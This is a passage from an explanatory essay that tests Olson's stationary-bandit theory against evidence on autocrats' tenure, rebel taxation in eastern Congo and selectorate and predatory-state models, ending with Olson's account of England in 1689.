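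A ruler who is likely to lose power soon cannot credibly promise a low tax. People produce before he collects, so he could break his promise and take the whole harvest. If he did, nobody would produce anything taxable for him again. In the simplest version of the model, he discounts the future only for h, his chance of losing power each year. Keeping to a tax rate t is then worth t/h harvests to him, while seizing everything is worth one. People therefore believe him only if t is at least as high as h. A ruler with a 60 per cent chance of falling each year cannot credibly promise a tax below 60 per cent.

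The table applies their equations to the economy in the earlier tax example, where a tax rate of one half raises the most revenue. The last column assumes that the ruler's chance of survival responds moderately to his conduct, so that going from no tax to complete confiscation would cut that chance by a quarter of its normal level.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Tax rate if his conduct does not affect survival | Tax rate if it does |
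|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 19% |
| 40% | 50% | 41% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |

People do best under a ruler who is fairly safe but could lose power by treating them badly. If his conduct doesn't affect his safety, he sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. If he is very unsafe, his conduct hardly matters, because nobody would believe a promise of lower taxes, so he charges 60 per cent even though he would collect more at 50.

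The table also shows how a ruler could become safer and treat people worse. Suppose a ruler with several rivals needs popular support and has a 40 per cent chance of losing power each year. He sets the tax at 41 per cent. If he defeats his rivals and his yearly risk falls to 10 per cent whatever he does, he raises the tax to 50 per cent, because he no longer needs popular support to stay in power. If the danger had instead been a foreign army that would attack however popular he was, he would not have kept taxes low to win support, and defeating it would not lead him to raise them.

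Competition in this model does not make the ruler safer. People expect any rival to tax at the same rate, so charging that rate gives him no advantage, and charging more would put him at a disadvantage. Grossman and Noh (1990), in *A Theory of Kleptocracy with Probabilistic Survival and Reputation*, state that a ruler will tax relatively benevolently only if doing so is both necessary and sufficient for a high chance of survival. A ruler who can survive by terror does not need to restrain his taxes, and one who will fall anyway gains little by doing so.

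Economic growth may also affect a ruler's survival. *Political instability and growth in dictatorships* (Overland, Simons and Spagat, 2005) models a dictator whose risk of losing power falls as the country accumulates capital, because a richer regime can buy off more of its opponents. If the country starts out poor, the dictator expects to fall soon whatever he does, so he plunders it, which makes his fall still more likely. If it starts out rich enough, he invests to prolong his rule, and the economy eventually grows faster than is good for its people, who give up too much consumption for the investment that keeps him in power.

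## What the evidence shows about tenure and plunder

Nobody has a record of how long past rulers expected to stay in power, so researchers have tested Olson's theory using observable facts, such as how many years a ruler has already served or whether he is a king. They find long-serving autocrats treat property somewhat better than new ones do, but it is hard to tell whether security is the reason. Stronger evidence, though from a much smaller area, comes from eastern Congo, where rebels taxed a group of villages until an army drove them out, and then came back to rob the same villages.

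### Years served as a guide to years left

Clague and colleagues tested the theory on data from 1969 to 1990. They used the number of years an autocrat had already ruled as a guide to how many more he could expect, mainly because coup attempts become much rarer after the first few years. Because the risk falls steeply at first and then levels off, they used the logarithm of years in power, which gives a rise from 2 years to 4 the same weight as a rise from 10 to 20.

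A leader's own tenure can be a poor guide to how far ahead he looks if his party or family will stay in power after him. A Mexican president served a single six-year term, but the party that chose him, the PRI, expected to govern for much longer. The researchers therefore also counted the ruling group's time in power, a count that normally restarts only when outsiders take over. Egypt under Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak counts as three reigns by the first method and one by the second.

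They had no direct measure of plunder either, so they used six signs of how safe property and contracts were. One was contract-intensive money, the share of a country's money that people hold in forms other than currency, mostly bank deposits. If a country's money totals 100 coins and people hold 40 in cash, the measure is 0.6. Unlike someone holding cash, a depositor relies on the bank to repay him and on the ruler to leave the account alone.

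Two other measures came from firms that sell risk ratings to foreign investors. The International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) rates the risk of expropriation and of broken government contracts, along with corruption, the bureaucracy and the rule of law. Business Environmental Risk Intelligence (BERI) rates contract enforcement, the risk of nationalisation, bureaucratic delays and infrastructure. The fourth was a credit rating based on international bankers' opinions of how likely a government was to default. The last two were the currency's loss of value through inflation and the black-market premium, which is the extra price people pay for foreign currency when they cannot get it at the official rate.

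Olson counts default and inflation as forms of plunder. Infrastructure and the quality of the bureaucracy are less direct evidence, since both may improve simply because a government has had time to build roads and train clerks.

### How much longer tenure mattered

Autocrats who lasted longer did better on all six measures. On three of them (the ICRG index, the credit rating and the currency), the difference was too large to be easily explained by chance.

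The first two columns of figures in the table are predictions for an autocracy in 1980 with an income of 2,500 dollars per person. The last column comes from a separate calculation that compares each country only with itself at other times. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Measure | After 2 years in power | After 25 years | Change from year 2 to year 25 within one country |
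|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-intensive money (0 to 1) | 0.734 | 0.751 | +0.034* |
| ICRG index (0 to 50) | 16.7 | 20.1* | +1.3* |
| BERI index (0 to 16) | 7.4 | 8.0 | +1.5* |
| Credit rating (0 to 100) | 37.7 | 43.9* | +1.4 |
| Currency depreciation (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.125* | −0.037* |
| Black-market premium (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.253 | −0.145* |

Most of these differences are modest. Twenty-three more years in power are associated with a credit rating about 6 points higher, roughly half of what a doubling of national income would add, and with almost no change in contract-intensive money. The ICRG index is 3.4 points higher, a larger difference than a doubling of income would make, but the country still scores only 20 out of 50.

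Comparing each country with itself over time is a stricter test than comparing countries with each other, because it removes any difference between them that stays constant. Deep ethnic divisions, for example, might lead to both frequent coups and bad courts, which could look like an effect of short tenure in a comparison between countries. In the comparison within countries, longer tenure still went with better results on all six measures, and five of the six associations were significant.

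The pattern was also strongest among the rulers it should affect most. Elected leaders cannot usually seize property at will, and their time in office made a significant difference only to the credit rating. Among autocrats, tenure mattered mainly where the legislature was powerless. Where the legislature had some power, contract-intensive money was the only measure that clearly improved with the ruler's years in office. But the data included far fewer autocrats of this kind, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

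### Whether good treatment lengthens reigns

Rulers who protect property may last longer because they protect it. In Grossman and Noh's model, the ruler taxes lightly because doing so helps him survive. Clague and colleagues looked for evidence of this effect in several ways.

Researchers first checked whether current property rights matched the ruler's tenure in the following year better than his tenure in the previous year, as they might if good policy came before long tenure. Neither matched better. This is a weak test, because a surviving ruler's tenure rises by one each year, so the two measures are nearly the same variable.

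The comparison with elected leaders is more persuasive. A prime minister's survival presumably depends on his policies at least as much as a dictator's does. If good policy were producing long tenure, the link between them should be at least as strong among elected leaders, but within countries it was weaker on five of the six measures.

The researchers also predicted each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted, neither of which his own policies could have changed, and asked whether longer predicted tenure went with safer property. The estimates were larger than before for the ICRG index, the credit rating and the currency, but of these three only the currency estimate was significant. The estimate for contract-intensive money was also significant, but in the wrong direction, since longer tenure went with less of it. The two predictors explained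 only 12 per cent of the variation in tenure, so the estimates were very imprecise, and the researchers had doubted from the start that the predictors were suitable.

The table may also understate the effect of security. Some insecure autocrats stay in power because they seize property and pay their soldiers with it. They appear in the data as rulers with long reigns and poor property rights, which weakens the link that Olson predicts.

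### What years served cannot show

The measured risk of a coup might fall with time in office even if no individual ruler became safer. Suppose that half of all new autocrats face a 30 per cent chance of overthrow every year and the other half face 5 per cent. The average risk in the first year is 17.5 per cent. After six years, most of the high-risk group have been overthrown and the average risk among the survivors is about 8.4 per cent, although each survivor faces the same risk as when he took power. An autocrat who knew which group he was in would have no reason to plan further ahead in his seventh year than in his first.

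Clague and colleagues think rulers do consolidate their power, because officers get used to obeying. Their main worry is that able rulers may both last longer and govern better. To check, they added the final length of each autocrat's reign to the calculation. If ability explained the pattern, a ruler who would eventually last thirty years should already protect property well in his second year. The final length of the reign never made a significant difference. Years already served were still associated with better results on five of the six measures, and the association was significant on three of those.

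This counts against the explanation from ability, but it is also a slight problem for Olson's theory, which is about the years a ruler has left. In this test, safer property went with the years he had already served. Suppose two autocrats are in their fifth year, and one will fall next year and the other in twenty-five years. If the second man had any inkling of this, he should have plundered less, but the figures don't clearly show that he did. The two men may not have known how long they had, and the estimates are too rough to rule out a real difference.

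Property could become safer as a reign goes on for reasons other than the ruler's longer horizon. A man who seizes power in a coup begins his reign in disorder, which may die down regardless of his plans. He may learn from early mistakes. He may also have taken most of what was worth taking in his first years, in which case we can infer little about his restraint from later calm.

Years in office are most misleading as a measure of how long a ruler expects to stay in power when his reign is about to end. Mobutu Sese Seko had ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, since 1965, so by this measure he expected to stay longest in 1997, when rebels were marching on his capital.

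### Kings, dynasties and growth

Knutsen and Fjelde (2013), in *Property rights in dictatorships*, compare types of regime instead of years in power. They report that monarchies protected property relatively well compared with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies, and even compared with democracies. Their explanation involves the people around the ruler as well as the ruler. Insiders in a military regime may not know whether they will survive the general's fall, so they have reason to grab what they can. In a dynasty, both the king and his courtiers have a fair idea of who will rule next.

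This fits Olson's remarks about kings, but being a king is not the same as having a long horizon. Several of today's ruling monarchies are on the Persian Gulf and live largely off oil, and a ruler with oil money has less need to rob merchants, however long he expects to reign. Besley and Reynal-Querol's work on hereditary leaders has a similar difficulty, because they attribute their results to the family's fear of losing the throne, which is close to the opposite of security.

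*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2015) reports that economies tended to do worse the longer a dictator stayed in office. This need not contradict Clague and colleagues, since growth can slow for many reasons while property stays fairly safe. Rulers may also improve at first and get worse later. Because the logarithm of tenure gives so much weight to a ruler's early years, Clague and colleagues could have picked up the early improvement and missed a later decline.

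Growth figures from dictatorships also need some caution. Martínez (2022) compared official growth with satellite records of night-time lights and found signs that autocracies exaggerate. Comparisons among dictators still work if they all exaggerate equally. But if entrenched dictators have more control over their statisticians, their growth looks better than it is, and Papaioannou and van Zanden's finding would understate the damage from long tenure. Clague and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because three of their six measures came from foreign firms and bankers, although their inflation and money figures ultimately depend on government reports.

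These studies therefore agree less than they first appear to. Some measure how long a ruler has already held power and others compare kings with generals, but none measures how long a ruler expects to stay in power. They also define good rule differently, as safe deposits, low inflation or growth. A better test would track what people did after losing control of a place for reasons unrelated to how they had ruled it.

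### Armed groups that settled down

Eastern Congo has had many armed groups and little central government since the 1990s, so researchers can watch bandits settle or start roving again within a few years. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Sánchez de la Sierra studied what made armed groups settle, using yearly records of their behaviour in 650 places going back to 1995.

One of these groups, the NDC-R, shows how far the process can go. In 2017 it had about 2,400 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed more than 38,000 adults. According to Sánchez de la Sierra, it held a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax and gave taxpayers tokens as receipts. It also taxed businesses at 10 per cent of turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's. It punished theft and tax evasion and had its own logo and anthem.

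To find out why groups settle, Sánchez de la Sierra looked at two rises in mineral prices that the groups had not caused. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, whose parts required coltan, a bulky ore found in eastern Congo. Speculation pushed the price of coltan from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram, and the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose more gradually, and especially after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place for their money.

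When coltan became more valuable, armed groups took control of coltan mines, kept other groups out and taxed the ore at illegal customs posts. They did this mainly at mines near airports, from which traders could fly the ore out. Gold is harder to tax at the mine because a miner can hide a day's output in his pocket. When gold became more valuable, armed men, often members of the Congolese army working for themselves, settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. There they sold work permits, taxed households and market stalls, and set up offices and courts to support the collection.

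A bandit's decision to settle therefore depends partly on whether he can see something worth taxing. However, the study is weak evidence about time horizons, because a higher coltan price makes a mine worth holding but also attracts rivals, so the group that holds it may become less secure. Sánchez de la Sierra later made this objection himself in a study he co-wrote on rebels who lost their villages.

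### Rebels who lost their villages

The rebels belonged to the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group that grew out of the forces responsible for the 1994 genocide. From 2005, some of its factions controlled and taxed much of Basile, a remote chiefdom in South Kivu province. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) describe how the rebels behaved there before and after an army drove them out.

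By 2008 the FDLR was acting much like Olson's stationary bandit. It collected a poll tax in 94 per cent of its villages and tolls in 83 per cent, and it ran courts. Households paid it about 65 dollars a year on average, which the researchers think was most likely between 7 and 11 per cent of their income. Some village chiefs had asked it to send fighters to protect them. In a given year, about 6 per cent of its villages suffered an attack by any armed group, half the rate elsewhere. The FDLR had few ties to the local population, so affection probably does not explain its restraint. It also kept pillaging villages it did not control.

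In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Operation Kimia II, with about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The FDLR left the targeted villages without a fight and settled in a nearby forest. By 2011 it had lost 90 per cent of the villages it had held in Basile. The Congolese government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so it was not a response to how the FDLR treated these villages.

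The army was strong enough to stop the FDLR from taxing the villages but too thinly spread to protect them. Its soldiers often lived in distant barracks, and fighters could walk in from the forest at night, rob people and leave. In villages the FDLR had controlled, the yearly chance of an FDLR attack rose from 7 to 24 per cent. Kidnapping and rape also increased. Attacks stayed high for four or five years, until the state secured the area and the fighters went elsewhere to look for income.

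Villagers' taxes fell at the same time, from about $17,900 to $10,600 a year per village, and they now paid them informally to state officers. Like the peasants who owe tax to two warlords, the villagers had two groups taking from them, but here only the state officers collected taxes, while the other group robbed them.

Henn and colleagues found that the attacks were overwhelmingly for theft, after considering whether the fighters wanted revenge or were trying to win back territory. The FDLR used informants to locate valuables and avoided villages where soldiers were staying. The increase was limited to the factions that had lost villages, which counts against a general rise in violence. In the months after the operation began, the FDLR's leaders ordered attacks on civilians across the country, but that campaign was brief and reached far beyond Basile.

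One villager said that armed men who do not hold a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save". Former fighters gave similar explanations in *On the Ends of the State* (2021), an earlier draft of the study. One said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it", explaining that when his group knew it would soon have to leave a village, it stole as much as it could first.

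The result rests on a small number of places. Of the 239 villages the researchers surveyed in the two Kivu provinces, only 18 were in Basile. They pieced together each village's history from interviews in South Kivu in 2012 and 2013 and in North Kivu in 2015. People might remember recent attacks better than attacks from ten years earlier. However, in the draft, the researchers found the same rise in a public database of violent events, which makes faulty memory a less likely explanation.

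A harder problem is that the operation ended both the rebels' current income and their prospect of taxing the villages in future. Hungry men in a forest might start robbing people even if they were patient and expected to live for decades. Olson's theory does better at explaining why the same men had pillaged other people's villages and spared their own. But they could have spared their own because they collected all the taxes there or because they expected to keep collecting them, and the FDLR lost both together. A cleaner test would follow rebels who were still collecting taxes and had just learned that an army would arrive next year. The fighter who described stealing as much as possible before leaving was talking about this situation, but his account is one man's testimony and doesn't measure the effect.

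The researchers also studied the Sun City peace agreement, under which the government took several rebel groups into the national army and gained control of their villages. Violence in those villages did not rise. In the longer run, though, the agreement encouraged new armed groups to form, perhaps because they also hoped for a deal, and the army suffered from mutinies and rival chains of command. Across Africa, rebel violence against civilians has tended to rise moderately after governments retake territory by force, but not after peace agreements. This difference is only a correlation, and it may arise because governments negotiate with the rebels who are easiest to satisfy.

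### When there is less to tax

A bandit can remain secure and still turn to looting if the income he taxes disappears. In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act. To cut off money to warlords, one section of the law discouraged manufacturers from buying tin, tungsten and tantalum (the metal in coltan) from eastern Congo. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, used Olson's theory to study whether that section of the law made civilians safer.

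A ruler might still plunder when his hold on power hasn't changed, if tax revenue falls. Under the seizure rule, Olson's ruler spares a flock of hens worth 20 coins if it brings in 5 a year in tax and his risk of losing power is 10 per cent. At the same risk, he takes the hens if the tax falls to 2 coins while they still sell for 20. An armed group near a tin mine is in a similar position when the buyers leave. The miners' wages no longer bring in much tax, but their food and household goods are still worth stealing.

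Parker and Vadheim used the locations of mines and violent events from 2004 to 2012 to compare mining areas affected by the policy with unaffected ones. According to the Cato Institute's summary, looting of civilians increased, and battles between armed groups shifted towards gold mines, which the law left unregulated in practice. In *Dodd-Frank and Death in the Congo*, an interview with Slade, Parker said that, according to a working-paper estimate, looting and attacks on civilians had tripled in frequency.

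However, the Congolese government also banned mining in three provinces during 2010 and 2011, and an earlier draft by Parker and Vadheim (2014) treats the ban and the American law together. The period overlaps with the aftermath of Kimia II, and the FDLR's former villages were much more likely than others to have coltan mines, so each study's estimates may include some of the violence that the other explains. This is probably less of a problem for Henn and colleagues, because the FDLR had already lost most of its tax income when the mining policies took effect.

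*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (2026) extends the period studied to 2022 and tries to correct for better recording of violent events, which could make later years look more violent. It suggests that armed groups increasingly fought over gold mines because gold is easy to carry and hard to trace. If so, the groups responded partly by looting and partly by fighting for a new tax base.

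In these studies, as in the work on coltan prices, the value of what armed groups could take changed. The groups settled when there was more to tax and looted when there was less. This is good evidence that bandits respond to their stake in what people produce, but it doesn't show what happens when the stake stays the same and only the danger changes.

### What follows for premises 2 and 5

Premise 2 is that insecurity makes short-sighted conduct advantageous. The FDLR's behaviour supports this, although the fighters lost their income as well as their prospects. The study of autocrats also supports it and covers many more countries, but it relies on a doubtful measure of security. Together, they make it reasonable to believe that insecurity often leads to plunder.

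Threats to a ruler's power don't always lead to more plunder. In 1987, Medellín, Colombia, redrew its internal borders, which left some blocks closer to state security forces than others for the next three decades. If pressure from a stronger rival made gangs short-sighted, the gangs closer to the police should have governed less and robbed more. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues found that those gangs came to govern more over time, mostly where there was the most drug money to make. Gang leaders explained that they kept order to protect this income from the police. An orderly, loyal neighbourhood gives the police fewer reasons to come and fewer people willing to talk to them.

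The Medellín gangs could make themselves safer by treating people well, but the FDLR could not have stopped 30,000 soldiers by treating its villagers well. Grossman and Noh's model predicts this difference. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible when a ruler cannot reduce the dangers he faces by behaving better. When he can, fear of those dangers may restrain him, and removing that fear could make him behave worse.

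The evidence for premise 5, that a secure winner plans far ahead, is weaker. Most of the Congolese evidence shows what happened when armed men lost control of a place, and gaining secure control need not have the reverse effect. A group that has lost its villages has no future taxes to protect, but a group with secure control may still be too impatient to care about the taxes it could collect later. The closest thing to direct evidence is that FDLR pillaging in Basile fell steadily between 2005 and 2009, as the group established itself there. That fits premise 5, but a large war had recently ended, and violence might have declined anyway.

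In Clague and colleagues' data, autocrats treated property modestly better as their reigns went on, for reasons that remain uncertain. Even the longest-serving could still fear a coup, an invasion or a revolt. Premise 5 is about a ruler who has none of these to fear, so applying the trend to him means extrapolating well beyond any ruler in the data.

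## Why secure rulers may still plunder, and what limits on power add

Olson's secure ruler looks after his subjects because he lives off their taxes. But a real ruler may want something other than tax revenue, or may fear what a prosperous people could do to him. There is also some reason to think rulers behave better when they expect to leave office one day.

### Rulers who want power more than revenue

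The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, he objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser. He suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power, or perhaps something even more idiosyncratic.

Olson thinks rulers want money for what they can buy with it. He mentions the pyramids, Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes, but he thinks autocrats harm their subjects most by pursuing military power, international prestige and larger domains. Armies and prestige are expensive, so a ruler who wants them still has a reason to collect as much revenue as he can. On this view, Stalin wanted power and maximised revenue to get it.

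Olson adds that Stalin was unusually good at this. He says Stalin's method, "implicit tax-price discrimination", let Stalinist regimes take a larger share of output for their own purposes than any regime before them. It taxes the work people would do anyway at a high rate and extra work at a lower one. Suppose a man earns one coin an hour. He will work five hours a day even if the ruler takes 80 per cent of his pay, but he will work another five only if he keeps at least half of the extra pay. With a single tax rate, the ruler does best at 50 per cent and collects 5 coins a day. By charging 80 per cent on the first five hours and 50 per cent on the rest, the ruler collects 6.5 coins. The man still works ten hours but keeps 3.5 coins instead of 5.

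In the revenue model, the subjects' only protection was that they could produce less. A ruler who can tax different hours at different rates partly removes that protection. So Olson can answer Cowen by treating Stalin as a revenue-maximiser, but this answer gives little support to premise 6, that a secure winner's planning benefits those it rules.

The answer also fails if a ruler's aims conflict with revenue. A ruler who wants a big army needs productive subjects, but one who wants to destroy a social class or remake society according to a doctrine may ruin the people he taxes. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, whom a revenue-maximiser would have wanted alive and working. Mao may have wrongly expected the policy to raise output, so we can't infer his aims from the famine. Either way, a longer time horizon would not have saved the victims,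 and it might even make such a ruler worse. A ruler who plans to conquer his neighbours in twenty years has a reason to keep his people poor until then while he builds arms factories.

### Paying the people who keep a ruler in power

Even a ruler who only wants to stay in office may neglect most of his subjects. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed this idea into selectorate theory, notably in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. He can keep its members loyal with private rewards, such as cash and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone.

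Suppose 100 coins would build a road worth half a coin to each of 1,000 people. If the ruler depends on 20 generals, he can instead give them 5 coins each, which they would much rather have. If he depends on 400 voters, the same money comes to a quarter of a coin each, so they would rather have the road. The road is worth 500 coins to the country in both cases, but a ruler who needs fewer than 200 supporters pleases them more with cash.

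A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate can also make the ruler very safe. A general who helps to depose him cannot be sure of a place in the next ruler's coalition, and without one he loses his private rewards. The arrangement that protects the ruler also gives him a reason to neglect everyone outside the coalition.

One Olsonian reply is that the ruler has to raise the 100 coins before he can give them away. He still gains by building any road that brings in more tax than it costs, because it leaves him more cash for the generals. As long as he pays them in cash, his subjects are about as well off as under the ruler in the revenue model, who also built roads only for the tax. He may do more damage if he pays his supporters in other ways. If he gives a general the only licence to import cement, for example, the general will raise the price of cement for everyone who builds with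 it.

Clague and colleagues offer another reply. An insecure autocrat may seize property to pay his soldiers and other allies, but each extra payment probably buys less safety than the one before. Suppose 10 coins would raise an insecure ruler's chance of surviving the year from 60 to 70 per cent. If the throne is worth 200 coins to him, the payment gains him 20. A ruler who already has a 98 per cent chance might gain only half a percentage point, which is worth 2 coins even if he values his throne at 400. He does better to leave the 10 coins with people who will use them to produce taxable income.

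This explains why a secure ruler would stop raising his payments, but it doesn't show that he could stop making them. If his guards would desert him after a month without pay, he is secure only because he pays them every month.

Supporters may sometimes benefit the rest of the population. *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev 2014) reports Besley and Kudamatsu's finding that economically successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. Besley and Kudamatsu explain this by arguing that a selectorate can hold a leader to account. If they are right, a ruler who no longer needed supporters would save the cost of paying them, but nobody could dismiss him for ruling badly.

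### When prosperity creates rivals

Zaire had about 90,000 miles of road at independence. By the late 1970s, under Mobutu, only about 6,000 miles were left. Robinson (2001) argues in *When is a State Predatory?* that this was at least partly deliberate. Mobutu believed that roads would help people organise against him, and an undeveloped, fragmented country was easier to control.

In Robinson's model, the group in power decides how much to spend on infrastructure. More infrastructure raises output, but it also raises the chance that the group out of power can take over. The excluded group would like to promise that if the rulers build the infrastructure, they will either stay in office or be compensated for losing it. But nobody could enforce this promise once the excluded group was strong enough to break it, so the rulers may prefer to keep the country poor.

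An example with invented numbers shows how a longer horizon can make this worse. A ruler receives 50 coins a year while he holds power. A road would cost him 10 coins and raise his income to 55 a year. His time preference is 3 per cent. The table shows his net gain from building the road, with future income valued in the same way as the tax from the mill.

| Yearly chance of losing power without the road | Gain if the road doesn't affect his safety | Gain if it adds one percentage point to the danger |
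|---|---|---|
| 2% | +90 | −93 |
| 20% | +12 | +2 |
| 50% | −1 | −2 |

If the road doesn't affect how secure a ruler is, then the more secure he is, the more he gains from building it, as Olson says. The least secure ruler will probably fall before he recovers the cost.

If building the road makes a ruler more likely to lose power, the safest ruler loses most by building it. Power is worth 1,000 coins to him, and the road would raise his yearly chance of losing it from 2 to 3 per cent in return for 5 more coins a year. The ruler with a 20 per cent risk builds the road because power is worth much less to him. If his risk were cut to 2 per cent, he would not build it. More patience can also stop a ruler from building. The safest ruler would build the road if his time preference were 18 per cent instead of 3.

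Cowen makes a similar point without a model, suggesting that a stationary bandit may oppose liberalisation more strongly because he has more at stake.

Robinson finds that rulers are most likely to block development when holding power is worth a great deal. Minerals make this more likely, because they enrich whoever rules, whether or not he builds roads. So does a lack of educated workers, since roads then add less to output. How much each improvement helps the opposition also matters. When rulers get little more from the economy than anyone else, nobody tries to depose them, and a larger stake leads to better policy, as Olson predicts. Robinson also considers infrastructure that lasts, like the road in the example. Patience then gives the ruler a reason to build as well as a reason not to, and Robinson treats which is stronger as an empirical question.

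In *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, Park (2024) reaches a similar result through education. In this model, a dictator who invests in a poor country creates skilled jobs. Parents educate their children for these jobs, and educated people are more likely to want democracy and to join protests. While few people are educated, the dictator can invest fairly safely. Later he cuts investment to protect his position, and the more far-sighted he is, the poorer the country is when he does so. If the middle class poses no threat and investment pays well, he lets the economy keep growing.

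Robinson's cases include several dictators who held power for a long time and had a huge stake in their economies. Rafael Trujillo came to control about 85 per cent of the Dominican economy directly, yet he avoided building roads to country villages. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy, where income per head grew by only 0.8 per cent a year during their rule. In Haiti under the Duvaliers, the road network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 in 1969. The pattern also appeared in the early railway age, when the rulers of Russia and Austria feared that trains would carry revolution. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track, while Britain had 9,797.

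Robinson finds no evidence that the leaders who developed South Korea and Taiwan owned much of their economies or planned dynasties. Both countries redistributed land while facing a serious communist threat, which suggests that danger can also push a ruler towards better policies.

These are selected cases, and Trujillo and the Somozas got their large stakes by seizing land and businesses, so the stakes were partly a result of plunder. Olson's theory still does not easily explain why a man who already owned most of the country would not connect it by road. Robinson concedes that a dictator who ruled for decades may have expected to lose power at any moment. But he thinks the historical record is evidence against this for the Duvaliers and for the Somozas, who faced serious danger in only a few years of their rule.

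An Olsonian can reply that all these rulers blocked development because they could still lose power. A ruler who would be safe whatever he built, as in the middle column of the table, does build. The objection therefore applies to rulers who are safe only as long as their subjects stay poor. Robinson's later paper with Daron Acemoglu, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), supports this distinction. According to Polishchuk and Syunyaev's summary of it, both very stable and very unstable regimes are more likely to modernise than those in between. For premise 4, that the winner is secure, it therefore matters how the winner stays secure. If it does so by keeping people poor and disorganised, its long horizon gives it a reason to keep them that way.

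### Rulers who expect to leave office

A ruler who will soon be an ordinary citizen has a reason to want ordinary citizens' property safe. Polishchuk and Syunyaev model this motive with two groups that take turns in power. The ruling group decides what share of the income from property the owners may keep, and takes the rest. Its decision takes effect only after a delay, by which time the other group may be in power and taking that income instead.

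Suppose the ruling group owns a fifth of all property and values every doubling of its consumption equally. If it is certain to be in power when the new rule takes effect, it lets owners keep nothing. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being out of power, it lets them keep 12.5 per cent. If that chance is 40 per cent, it lets them keep half, because it may well be just another owner by then. With the same 40 per cent chance but two fifths of the property, it would let them keep two thirds.

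A ruling group therefore needs property to be protected only if it owns some and might lose power. Even then, property is never completely safe under both groups. A group protects it fully only if its share of property and its chance of being out of power add up to at least one. With two groups, this chance is always below one half, so each would have to own more than half of all property, which is impossible.

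In the model, property yields the same income however much the rulers take, which leaves out Olson's main reason for restraint. The model therefore shows that turnover can give rulers an additional motive for restraint, but not that secure rulers treat people worse. This motive also depends on how rulers leave, because a military ruler who expects his successor to kill him, or to rewrite the property laws immediately, gains nothing by leaving good courts behind.

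To test the idea, Polishchuk and Syunyaev compared 110 countries from 2000 to 2009. They measured turnover as the average share of important office-holders who left each year over the previous twenty years. They had no direct figures on what rulers owned, so they used income inequality as a stand-in. Across all countries, they found no clear link between turnover and the safety of property. But in the less democratic and more unequal countries, property was safer when turnover was higher. Turnover ten percentage points higher went with a score about 0.3 higher on an index of property safety whose standard deviation is about 1.4.

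That result comes from only 23 countries. In the less democratic countries with lower inequality, the estimated effect was less than half as large, but the estimate was so imprecise that the two effects may not differ. Inequality is also a crude stand-in, since the richest people in a country may have no part in governing it.

Polishchuk and Syunyaev also used a leader's years in office as a proxy for his wealth, assuming that autocrats enrich themselves over time. In the less democratic countries, turnover mattered more where the leader had served more than six years. This suggests another explanation for the finding that long-serving autocrats treat property better. They may have more wealth to protect and still think they could lose power. A ruler who could never lose power would lack that motive, however rich he became.

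### Promises that nobody can enforce

A far-sighted autocrat wants people to build mills that he can tax for decades, so he promises never to seize them. People will rely on this promise only if it is a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the person who made it could not break it or would be worse off for doing so. Olson argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no judge can overrule him. If he lost his heir or his army turned against him, he might gain by seizing the mills.

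Suppose a merchant can build a mill for 100 coins and earn 8 a year from it after tax, or earn 5 per cent a year on his money elsewhere. If he thinks the ruler will never seize the mill, it is worth 160 coins to him. If he thinks there is a 4 per cent chance each year that the ruler will seize it, it is worth only about 89, so he doesn't build it and the ruler loses the tax, even if he never meant to seize it.

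A ruler's fear of losing future taxes can make his promises partly credible, as in Grossman and Noh's model. But this works only while he cares about those taxes, and his subjects have to guess how long he will and what his successor will be like. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts. He grants that a strong dictator with good policies can make a poor country grow extraordinarily fast, but he thinks such growth lasts only one or two reigns.

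Consolidating power makes this problem worse, because a ruler who defeats his last rival also removes the last person who could have forced him to keep his word. He may become safer and more patient, but his subjects have less reason to trust him. An autocrat could collect more tax if someone were able to stop him from taking too much, but his power would then no longer be absolute.

### The stalemate of 1689

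It is hard to explain how a country comes to have rulers whose power is limited. People who overthrow an autocrat usually take his place because the position is so lucrative. Olson also doubts that misery alone will bring down an autocrat, because each subject would bear the full risk of rebelling and receive only a tiny share of the benefit.

He concludes that democracy is most likely to emerge by itself when each of the people who overthrow an autocrat would like to replace him but none is strong enough to. His main example is England, where the civil wars of the seventeenth century produced no lasting winner. The restored Stuart kings might have dominated the country, but they made so many mistakes that nearly all the rival factions united against them. When these factions made William and Mary joint monarchs in 1689, none of them could impose its will on the others, and none wanted the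 new monarchs to have that power. So they agreed that a Parliament including them all would be supreme, and they used independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect themselves from each other.

Few people could vote for that Parliament, but Olson counts the result as a democracy because it had competitive elections and several centres of power. He sees the wider franchise as a later development. He gives a similar account of the United States, where none of the thirteen colonies could control the others.

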